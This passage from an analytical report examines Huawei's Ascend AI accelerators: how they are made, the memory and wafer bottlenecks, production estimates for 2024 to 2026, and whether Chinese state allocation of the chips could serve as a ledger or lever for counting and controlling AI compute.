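# State allocation of Huawei Ascend chips as a way for Beijing to count and control AI compute

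## Ascend chips and what it means to meter compute

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators, which are processors designed to run the calculations in AI models. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Huawei has the largest share of China's AI chip market of any Chinese designer, and its customers want more chips than it can make, so someone has to decide who gets them. If the Chinese state takes part in that decision, it may gain a good record of where the country's AI computing power is, and possibly a way to limit what the owners do with it. These are separate results, and the shortage alone does not guarantee either.

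### What an accelerator consists of

An accelerator does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most of the work of training a model (adjusting its parameters on data) and of inference (running the finished model for users) consists of these operations. They are done by the die, a single piece of processed silicon. A die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so makers of big accelerators put two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory silicon stacked in layers, sits next to the dies, and a silicon base with very dense wiring connects the memory to them. The dies, memory and base together form the package.

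People in the industry use "chip" to mean either a die or a package. Nvidia announced a system as NVL144 in 2025 and renamed it NVL72 in 2026 because it had switched from counting dies to counting packages. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies, so the same ambiguity could double a count of Huawei's output. Huawei and Epoch AI count each package as one chip in their published Ascend figures.

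Packages go onto cards, which slot into servers or much larger machines. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, described the SuperPoD as a single logical machine made up of many physical ones. The general term for such a machine is supernode. The Atlas 900 A3, on sale since March 2025, links up to 384 Ascend 910Cs. The Atlas 950 links up to 8,192 of the newer 950DT and fills 160 cabinets across 1,000 square metres. A machine that size is much harder to hide than a single card, so the form in which Huawei sells a chip already affects how easily anyone could find it again.

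### Who makes Ascend chips and who buys them

Huawei designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to produce them. But a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company. Epoch expects the 950 series to depend much more on SMIC. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

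The buyers are fairly few and mostly large. By Xu's count, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip supernodes with just over 20 customers by September 2025, or about fifteen each. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), puts the total at over 1,000 by December 2026, across internet firms, telecom operators, finance, education, medicine, transport and manufacturing. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The only ranking of Ascend 950 buyers to have surfaced, in Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026), puts China Mobile first, followed by ByteDance, China Telecom and DeepSeek. Pravda.ru does not say who compiled the data, so the order deserves little weight. Still, it would not be surprising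 if two state-owned telecom operators were near the top.

Ascend chips matter so much because the United States has restricted China's access to the alternatives. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* traces the early steps. In May 2019, Washington put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to a company. In 2020 it stopped foreign foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's designs, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China. SMIC still managed to make 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, and one appeared in a Huawei phone released in August 2023. The United States also restricted Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022 and HBM in December 2024. Chinese firms responded partly by renting computing power abroad. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back,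 but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to these firms. American rules introduced in November 2026 now restrict this too, and orders for Ascend chips have jumped.

### The current models

Inference has two stages with different hardware demands. In prefill, the model reads the user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes its answer piece by piece and rereads its parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed determines how fast it can write. Huawei now builds separate chips for the two stages. Xu gives the roles and ratings of the 950 pair, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 910C's memory figures, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* gives the 960DT's specifications. One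 PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, and FP8 and FP4 are formats that store each number in eight or four bits.

| Chip | Role | Memory and bandwidth | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Leading model of 2025, before the split by task | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | About 0.78 PFLOPS; no FP8 |
| 950PR | Prefill, recommendation systems | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 1 PFLOPS FP8, 2 PFLOPS FP4 |
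| 950DT | Decode, training | 144 GB, 4.0 TB/s | 1 PFLOPS FP8, 2 PFLOPS FP4 |
| 960DT | Successor to the 950DT, due early 2027 | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s | 2 PFLOPS FP8, 4 PFLOPS FP4 |

The 910C's rating is a system total divided by 384, the number of chips in the system. Xu gave that total as up to 300 PFLOPS, without naming the number format. The 950DT reached Huawei's own cloud service in August 2026, but in December the training supernodes built from it were still in testing, with volume supply due around the turn of the year.

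Huawei's Xu called the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of the company's own. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type, because it has half the 910C's bandwidth and because a purported photograph shows it sitting too far from the dies to be HBM. If Epoch AI is right, a government that counted accelerators by their HBM stacks would miss the 950PR.

### Adding unlike chips together

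Any total that includes both a 910C and a 950PR needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, a chip's rated processing power as a fraction or multiple of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 rating by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS (a TFLOPS is a thousandth of a PFLOPS). For the 950DT:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100-equivalents

A full Atlas 950 supernode of 8,192 such chips therefore comes to about 4,100 H100-equivalents. The 910C cannot process FP8 directly, so Epoch AI uses 16-bit arithmetic, at which the H100 is rated at 989 TFLOPS. If Huawei's 300 PFLOPS was a 16-bit figure, one 910C comes to 0.79 H100-equivalents. The older chip thus counts for more than the newer one, which is plausible because Huawei cut the two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably to get more working dies out of SMIC's factories.

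An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic capacity on paper. The 950PR and 950DT are both rated at 0.51, although the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth and is the one Huawei designed for training. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall short of their ratings in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's published results for the 950DT suggest that it may exceed its rating for inference. Chinese media compared those results with public figures for Nvidia chips and placed the 950DT slightly above the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek had tuned its own code for the chip and nobody ran the two side by side.

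### What a compute ledger would record

A compute ledger is a record of how much AI computing capacity exists, who holds it and, at its fullest, what they use it for. Metering means measuring capacity or its use continuously, so that the ledger stays current. At least three different quantities could go into it:

- Chips made: how many working packages left the production line, and of which model.
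- Chips held: which organisation has how many, and where.
- Computation done: how many operations the chips performed, and on what task.

Factory and sales records can cover the making of chips and much of the holding. Computation is another matter, because it depends on things that happen after delivery:

operations = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that a job achieves. One full Atlas 950 supernode running for 30 days at 100 per cent utilisation would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at FP8. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An owner who trained a model on this machine for the month at 35 per cent utilisation would finish below that threshold, at about 7 × 10²⁴, and one who managed 50 per cent would finish just above it. An owner who spent the month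 answering users' queries would have trained nothing. The delivery record is the same in all three cases, because it shows only the most computation the machine could have done. That maximum is useful for assessing a holder with 40 such chips, who would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations even at full rated speed.

Four tests help to judge how good a ledger is.

A register's coverage is the share of all relevant compute that it records. Ascend chips are a large part of China's supply but well short of the whole. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) reports figures from the market research firm IDC showing that Huawei supplied 572,000, or 28 per cent, of the accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, against 678,000 from Nvidia. A perfect register of Ascend deliveries would have left out more than two-thirds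 of those shipments, as well as all the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Resolution means how detailed each entry is, especially whether it names the chips' holder and their use. Cloud services complicate this because Huawei runs some Ascend supernodes itself and rents them out, so the recorded holder is Huawei even though its customers are the ones training models.

A ledger also has to be timely. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend chip takes five months to make from the start of the wafer, and some recent buyers of the 950DT wait about a year for delivery after ordering. Counting orders, chips leaving the factory and machines switched on would give three different totals on any given day, each correct for its own purpose.

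Finally, someone other than the person who made an entry should be able to check it. Records of SMIC's output, for example, would not have included the 910C processor dies that came from TSMC, and it took a teardown of the package to find them.

### Knowing and controlling

A ledger is distinct from a lever, which is a means of changing what a chip holder does. IDC has something like a ledger of Chinese accelerator shipments but no power over any buyer. The American rules of November 2026 are closer to the opposite case, since Washington could influence Chinese firms without a full list of what they already owned. The rules bar data centres outside the United States from serving Chinese clients with significant computing power unless Washington grants a licence. They had an effect within days, when Tencent said it might need longer to develop a future model and Alibaba said it could scale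 back a long-term target for data centres.

A state might count its AI chips for ordinary industrial planning. According to CSIS, the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two equipment makers at the centre of a new drive for semiconductor self-reliance in March 2023. Officials running such a programme would want to know how many accelerators it produces, which sectors are short of them, and how much more memory or factory capacity to pay for. For most of this, totals accurate to within ten per cent would be good enough. Control over allocation would let the same officials send chips to the firms or uses they favour.

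The more demanding purpose is keeping a promise, to other states or to the public, to limit the training of the most capable AI models. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such a promise could be checked. In this design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model held in its memory. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how that model came about. Governments also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips. An Ascend ledger would be part of this monitoring, and the other two parts depend on it because an inspector cannot ask for snapshots from a cluster he does not know exists.

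Later proposals keep that role for chip accounting and add to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes, but warns that much of the technology still needs development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. Each government in such an agreement would need to convince the other that it was complying. A register that Chinese ministries trust would help them plan, but it would do little for verification if foreign inspectors were not allowed to check it against the machines.

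### The argument in premises

The claim that allocating Ascend chips lets Beijing count and control AI compute runs together several ideas. Scarcity means that buyers want more chips than exist. Concentration means that the chips pass through few hands on the way. Allocation is any decision, by the state or by a seller, about who receives scarce chips or scarce factory capacity. A seller can ration a scarce product without telling any ministry who got it, and a ministry can register a plentiful one, so each step needs its own evidence. Laid out in full, the argument has six premises:

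1. Advanced Chinese accelerators pass through a small number of supply points, such as SMIC's factories and a few memory makers, where someone could count them.
2. The state steers who receives the chips, as reports of its intervention at SMIC suggest. If Huawei alone decides, the record is a company's sales file, which the state would still have to obtain.
3. Deliveries reveal what buyers hold and what they do with it. Holdings and use can come apart here, since a delivery may settle who owns a chip and leave its use unknown.
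4. Imported Nvidia chips give the state no comparable record. Without this premise Ascend chips might still be countable, but switching to them would not improve Beijing's view.
5. Control over deliveries gives control over conduct. This is the step from ledger to lever, and it has to hold for chips already installed as well as for those a buyer is still waiting for.
6. All of this survives growth in supply, when buyers no longer queue and more firms make accelerators.

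## Why Ascend chips are scarce and how many are made

To make an Ascend chip, Huawei needs a foundry for the processor dies, a memory maker, and a packaging firm that can join the parts without damaging them. Few Chinese firms can do any of these jobs at scale, which supports the idea that the chips could be counted at a handful of points. But much of Huawei's output up to 2025 contained dies from Taiwan and memory from Korea, and about half of its 2026 output probably contains no HBM. A count taken only at SMIC, the Chinese foundry, or only at CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, would therefore have been badly wrong.

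### From wafer to package

SMIC makes the processor dies on 300-millimetre silicon wafers. For the 950 series it uses a process called N+3, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts in the 7-nanometre class. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which slows production and adds chances for error. The same article cites JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes.

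No Chinese foundry other than SMIC is known to make Ascend dies in volume. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) described a network of factories that Huawei was building for itself and cited reports that these could overtake SMIC within a year. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that two such factories were still not fully running and that their ownership was unclear.

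Not every die works, and the share that does is the yield. If defects land on the wafer at random, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI uses a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70 per cent of those dies work, only about 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies made on the same production line would work.

The memory is even harder to make. An HBM stack consists of dies of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers), a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that binds the layers together, as ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains. CXMT is the Chinese firm closest to making HBM at scale. Epoch AI assumes that a smaller firm, XMC, makes a tenth as much as CXMT. A third firm, JHICC, makes an older generation of HBM, mainly for verification and niche uses, according to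 TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

The 950DT needs HBM3 or something equally fast. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3. CXMT planned to launch it in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that it was delayed and that CXMT had still not placed orders for mass production.

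Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass testing and 70 per cent of the output survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. CXMT also has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a better margin. They estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect about 30,000 by the end of 2026, partly because they assume pressure from the government. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, but that Huawei was shipping it without naming a source.

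Packaging is a relative strength for China. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for other companies for decades, and Tongfu works with CXMT on HBM. But people familiar with Huawei's plans said in September 2025 that the shortage was partly due to the difficulty of joining two dies in one package, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails. Assembly could also limit the supply of HBM, which may stay short even if CXMT can make suitable dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

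### The wafer ceiling and the memory ceiling

About 80 dies the size of the 910C's (665 mm²) fit on a wafer. If SMIC gave Ascend 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Patel and colleagues thought Ascend would need, and 40 per cent of the dies worked, it would make about 640,000 working dies a month. SMIC does not publish its yields, so the 40 per cent is an assumption.

20,000 × 80 × 0.40 = 640,000 good dies a month

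640,000 ÷ 2 = 320,000 910Cs a month, or about 3.8 million a year

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. Each 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, for a total of 128 GB.

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 910Cs a year

The wafer limit of 320,000 is per month and the memory limit of 250,000 is per year, so the memory limit is about one-fifteenth of the annual wafer limit.

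The result does not depend much on the assumed yield. Making 250,000 910Cs takes 500,000 good dies, and 20,000 wafers a month can hold 19 million dies a year, so yield would have to fall below 3 per cent before dies became the tighter limit. At a 40 per cent yield, SMIC would have to cut Ascend's share to about 1,300 wafers a month to have the same effect. That is 3 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, which Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated at 45,000 wafers a month.

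The ceilings depend on the chip's design. A 950DT uses four HBM stacks, so 2 million stacks of a suitable type would supply 500,000 chips. Its dies are also smaller, at about 400 mm² each, so about 143 fit on a wafer. At the defect rate implied by a 40 per cent yield on the larger die, about 58 per cent of them would work. That gives roughly 82 good dies per wafer, compared with 32 for the larger die. Huawei's redesign therefore eased the limits on both memory and dies, though each chip can do less arithmetic.

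Secondary accounts quote the SemiAnalysis figures inconsistently, partly because the original appears to contain an error. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies per month, but 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of this size, even if every die works. They also write that SMIC's whole advanced capacity could produce tens of millions a year, which is consistent with the roughly 17 million dies that 45,000 wafers a month would yield at 40 per cent. They probably meant "per year" in the first claim.

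Patel and colleagues give two estimates of how many Ascend chips SMIC's dies could have supported in 2025 without the memory shortage, nearly 1.5 million in one passage and 1.175 million in another. They also wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* wrongly applies that limit to 2025.

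### Dies from TSMC and memory from Korea

China makes so little HBM that Huawei could not have made the chips it has already sold without foreign parts. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. They estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were dual-die 910Cs. If the rest of the 2025 chips were single-die models, Huawei needed at most about 2.2 million dies for the two years. The TSMC dies could have been enough for all of these chips, provided most of the dies worked. SMIC was also making dies in both years, and in 2025 it made more than Huawei had memory for. SMIC's production records would therefore have left out the TSMC dies in finished chips and included SMIC dies that could not yet be used for lack of memory.

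The memory came from Korea, mostly in one rush. Washington announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Chinese firms ended up with about 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks some of it lasted into 2026. Its reasoning, with 16 GB per stack, goes like this:

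1. Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With one package in five failing, these took about 7.6 million stacks.
3. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

China also obtains high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through smuggling. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in other countries that ship it to China in partly assembled modules that do not count as finished processors. The HBM can then be removed and packaged with a Chinese chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs. It infers the volume smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative.

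### Whether SMIC or memory is to blame

In September 2025, Bloomberg attributed the shortage to SMIC's disappointing yields and the two-die package. Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the limit on production in May 2026, because the 750,000 950PRs Huawei hoped to make looked too few to meet demand. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI blame memory supply instead. They have the better case for any chip with HBM, and the calculation above is only part of that case.

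According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax its restrictions on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. It would probably have asked for at least one of these if its main problem were making processor dies.

Prices also suggest that memory is limiting production. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 per cent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The 950PR, which contains the same processor dies, cost just over 80,000 yuan, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*. If Huawei were mainly short of dies, it would do better to put them into 950DTs. It probably doesn't because it lacks the memory. The comparison is slightly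 unfair because the 950PR went into production months before the 950DT.

The case that SMIC limits production is stronger for the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks this chip doesn't use HBM. If so, an HBM shortage can't limit its production. Outsiders also don't know the yield of SMIC's N+3 process. At 58 per cent yield, the 1.07 million 950-series chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would need only about 2,200 wafers a month. At 10 per cent, they would need about 12,500, a fifth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. Phone chips and other designers' accelerators also need some of those wafers.

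Estimates of SMIC's capacity are also hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all processes at 22 nanometres and below, while Patel and colleagues put the 7-nanometre lines alone at 45,000 by the end of that year. If the lower figures are right, SMIC can give Ascend fewer additional wafers.

The bottleneck probably depends on the chip model. Memory supply limits production of the 910C and the 950DT, while the 950PR may be short of wafers, good dies or packaging. Memory shortages also affect the 950PR to some extent, because ordinary DRAM is scarce worldwide. Its price rose by about a third between the start of the year and September.

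### Production estimates for 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. It works out how many chips each source of memory could support and adds them up:

- 750,000 950PRs with memory other than HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with what remains of the Korean stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

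The 950 series counts as 0.505 H100-equivalents per chip and the 910C as about 0.79, so the total is

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Huawei's total would be just under 4 per cent of that.

The largest item on the list, the 950PR, is a figure from Huawei's plans. In March, before mass production had begun, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei meant to ship around 750,000 of them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). They also said that the standard version used ordinary DDR memory, which supports Epoch AI's view of the chip, but they mentioned a more expensive version with HBM. If Huawei makes many of those, they will use HBM stacks that the 950DT also needs, and Epoch AI's total will be too high. Epoch AI notes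 that The Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million chips for 2026. That figure was Huawei's own expectation, as is half of Epoch AI's total, so the match is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers as year-end levels and assumes a five-month production time. Together, these assumptions reduce the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Using JP Morgan's eight-month production time would reduce it by perhaps another third if CXMT expands steadily. If Downing is right that no Chinese firm had HBM in volume by late November, some of these 950DTs either do not exist yet or contain memory from another source.

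American officials have given both the lowest and the highest estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's capacity for that year would be "at or below 200,000", in the wording of *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presents this as a reply to lawmakers who worried that China was catching up. Six months later, the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, and a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that this decision took account of estimates of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026. Even 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the Korean stockpile and a year of CXMT's expected output combined.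 Both numbers call for caution because each suited the policy that officials were defending at the time.

| Source | Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Chips shipped |
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 2025 | 200,000 at most | Production capacity |
| Gulf News | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies, including inventory |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Chips shipped |
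| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Chips made |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM only |
| Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including inventory |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips, with memory of any kind or origin |
| Officials cited by the House Select Committee on China | 2026 | "A few million" | 910C capacity |

Some of these differences disappear when the figures cover the same thing. Patel and colleagues' 2026 figure covers only chips with Chinese HBM. It is about a fifth of Epoch AI's total, but Epoch AI's figure for those chips alone is 240,000. The two sources are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers. Patel and colleagues did not foresee that Huawei would sell hundreds of thousands of chips with slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

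The Bloomberg figure of 1.6 million for 2026 counts dies, so it isn't directly comparable to Epoch AI's 1.5 million. It covers 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a newer chip with four, or 700,000 packages in total, and leaves out the 950PR.

The estimates for 2025 conflict. The Bloomberg report implies about 300,000 910Cs that year, less than half of Patel and colleagues' 653,000. Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000, with about 100,000 more reserved mainly for its own cloud business. Kessler's number may have covered only the chips for outside customers, or it may have left out chips with TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues thought Kessler's number was wrong.

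Feith (2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. This falls between Epoch AI's figure of 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for all Ascend chips and the roughly 0.5 per cent for those with Chinese HBM.

Huawei's own statements allow a rough check on analysts' estimates of total 910C output. The company counts more than 1,000 deployed supernodes, which City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* identifies as 910C machines. At 384 chips each, that is about 384,000 chips, not counting any in ordinary servers. The analysts' estimates are well above this.

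The other check is revenue. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on its orders. At the prices Ámbito gives for earlier in the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion, which is more than Huawei expected even before counting any 950DTs. The production and revenue figures could both be right if few 950DTs reach paying customers before 2027, or if Huawei keeps a good part of its output for itself.

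Outsiders have limited information about Ascend production, and their estimates for a single year range from 200,000 to 805,000. They rely on teardowns, unnamed insiders, distributors' accounts and company filings, and Wang and colleagues point out that the prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing does not even mention HBM. Beijing may be less uncertain, because officials could ask SMIC how many wafers it starts, CXMT how many HBM stacks it ships and Huawei how many packages pass its tests. The production estimates do not show whether officials have asked for these figures. State investors will still hold well over 30 per cent of CXMT after the listing. Smuggled memory would be the hardest part to trace, but Huawei still has to test the packages that contain it before selling them.

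## Who decides which buyers get the chips

Several parties influence where Ascend chips end up. Officials can influence how much factory capacity Huawei gets. State-owned companies order chips under rules that limit which brands they may buy. Huawei decides whose order to fill first, and high prices deter some buyers. These are all forms of allocation, but they allocate different things, and different parties hold the records.

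| Kind of allocation | Who decides | What they divide | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| State direction of factory capacity | Officials, through SMIC | Wafers, among chip designers | SMIC, and officials if they ask for it |
| State purchasing | State-owned buyers, within central rules | Orders, among suppliers | The buyer, its suppliers and partly the public |
| Huawei's choice of customers | Huawei | Finished chips and delivery dates | Huawei |
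| Price | Sellers, and buyers who pay or give up | Finished chips | Sellers, in their invoices |

### The intervention at SMIC

The main evidence that Beijing steers Ascend supply is a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025, reprinted in Mint as *America’s chip restrictions are biting in China*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the government had "begun intervening" in how SMIC's output is distributed, and that officials were trying to prioritize Huawei's needs. The report does not name an agency, give a number of wafers or cite a written order. The industry ministry, SMIC and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment.

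Officials who intervene at SMIC are choosing between Huawei and other chip designers, not between chip buyers such as ByteDance and China Mobile. Several retellings of the Journal's report lost this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* described officials as overseeing the allocation of the remaining high-end parts, which sounds like finished processors. The Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* began with the distribution of domestically produced AI chips, though its next paragraph described the intervention at SMIC correctly. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* changed "intervening" to rationing, and investingLive's *Huawei gains state backing as chip shortages worsen under U.S. curbs* changed it to an order to SMIC.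 Anyone who read only these versions could conclude that a ministry keeps a list of who gets each Ascend, which the Journal's sources did not claim.

No later English-language report has surfaced of a ministry rationing finished Ascend chips among buyers. This is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because officials could give such instructions privately and Chinese-language outlets may have reported something that English ones missed. Still, Reuters and Bloomberg have both found people willing to discuss Ascend orders, prices and waiting times, and in their accounts Huawei decides which buyers get the chips.

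An intervention like the one at SMIC would produce a record of how many wafers were allotted to each chip designer. Officials who also knew the yield could use it to estimate how many Ascend dies to expect. The record would not show who will own the chips.

Whether Huawei's priority at SMIC led to more Ascends depends on what was holding production back. On the earlier assumption of a 40 per cent yield, Huawei needed only about 1,300 wafers a month to use up a year's supply of Chinese HBM, so extra wafers would not have helped much. But the Journal also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that 95 of every 100 pieces of silicon SMIC makes for the 910C could be unusable. At a 5 per cent yield, a wafer with room for 80 dies gives four good ones, enough for two 910Cs:

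250,000 ÷ 2 = 125,000 wafers a year, or about 10,400 a month

That is nearly a quarter of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. With yields that low, Huawei would have been crowding out other chip designers, which would have given officials a practical reason to intervene.

Other designers seem to be short of capacity. MetaX, a smaller accelerator company in Shanghai, designs chips for older, more available manufacturing technology and joins two or more of them to make up for the lower performance. Every advanced wafer that goes to Huawei instead of a rival also increases the share of China's AI chips that Huawei distributes, so the intervention makes Huawei's own choices about buyers matter more.

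One of those choices is between AI chips and phone chips. Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has conceded that China's advanced chipmaking capacity cannot meet demand for both, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Officials who reserve wafers for Huawei may therefore not have decided how many will be used for Ascends.

### Rules for state buyers

State-owned bodies have less freedom than private firms to choose their chips. A government directive reportedly requires new data centres funded with state capital to use only domestic AI chips. The Asia Business Daily dates the first report of this directive to 5 November 2025. The Journal's sources said that officials had also told state-owned data centres to stop using Nvidia's chips, and that some centres had taken theirs out of service. Beijing can also block private firms' Nvidia purchases, as it did with the H200, according to The Decoder's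 *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

A rule against foreign chips increases demand for Ascends, but it doesn't reserve any for a particular buyer or oblige buyers to choose Huawei. In 2026, two state security-testing bodies certified nine domestic AI chips for state procurement (Tom's Hardware, *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*). The certificates last three years, and government agencies and centrally owned enterprises use the list as a catalogue. It covers seven vendors, including Alibaba, MetaX and Moore Threads. Huawei's entries are the Ascend 310 and 910, both older than the 950 series. Cambricon, one of Huawei's main domestic rivals, is missing, although an unnamed source said submitting chips for testing is voluntary.

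The central rules create a protected market with several suppliers. State-owned companies then decide how much to buy from each, and the largest do so through public tenders.

### What the operators' tenders disclose

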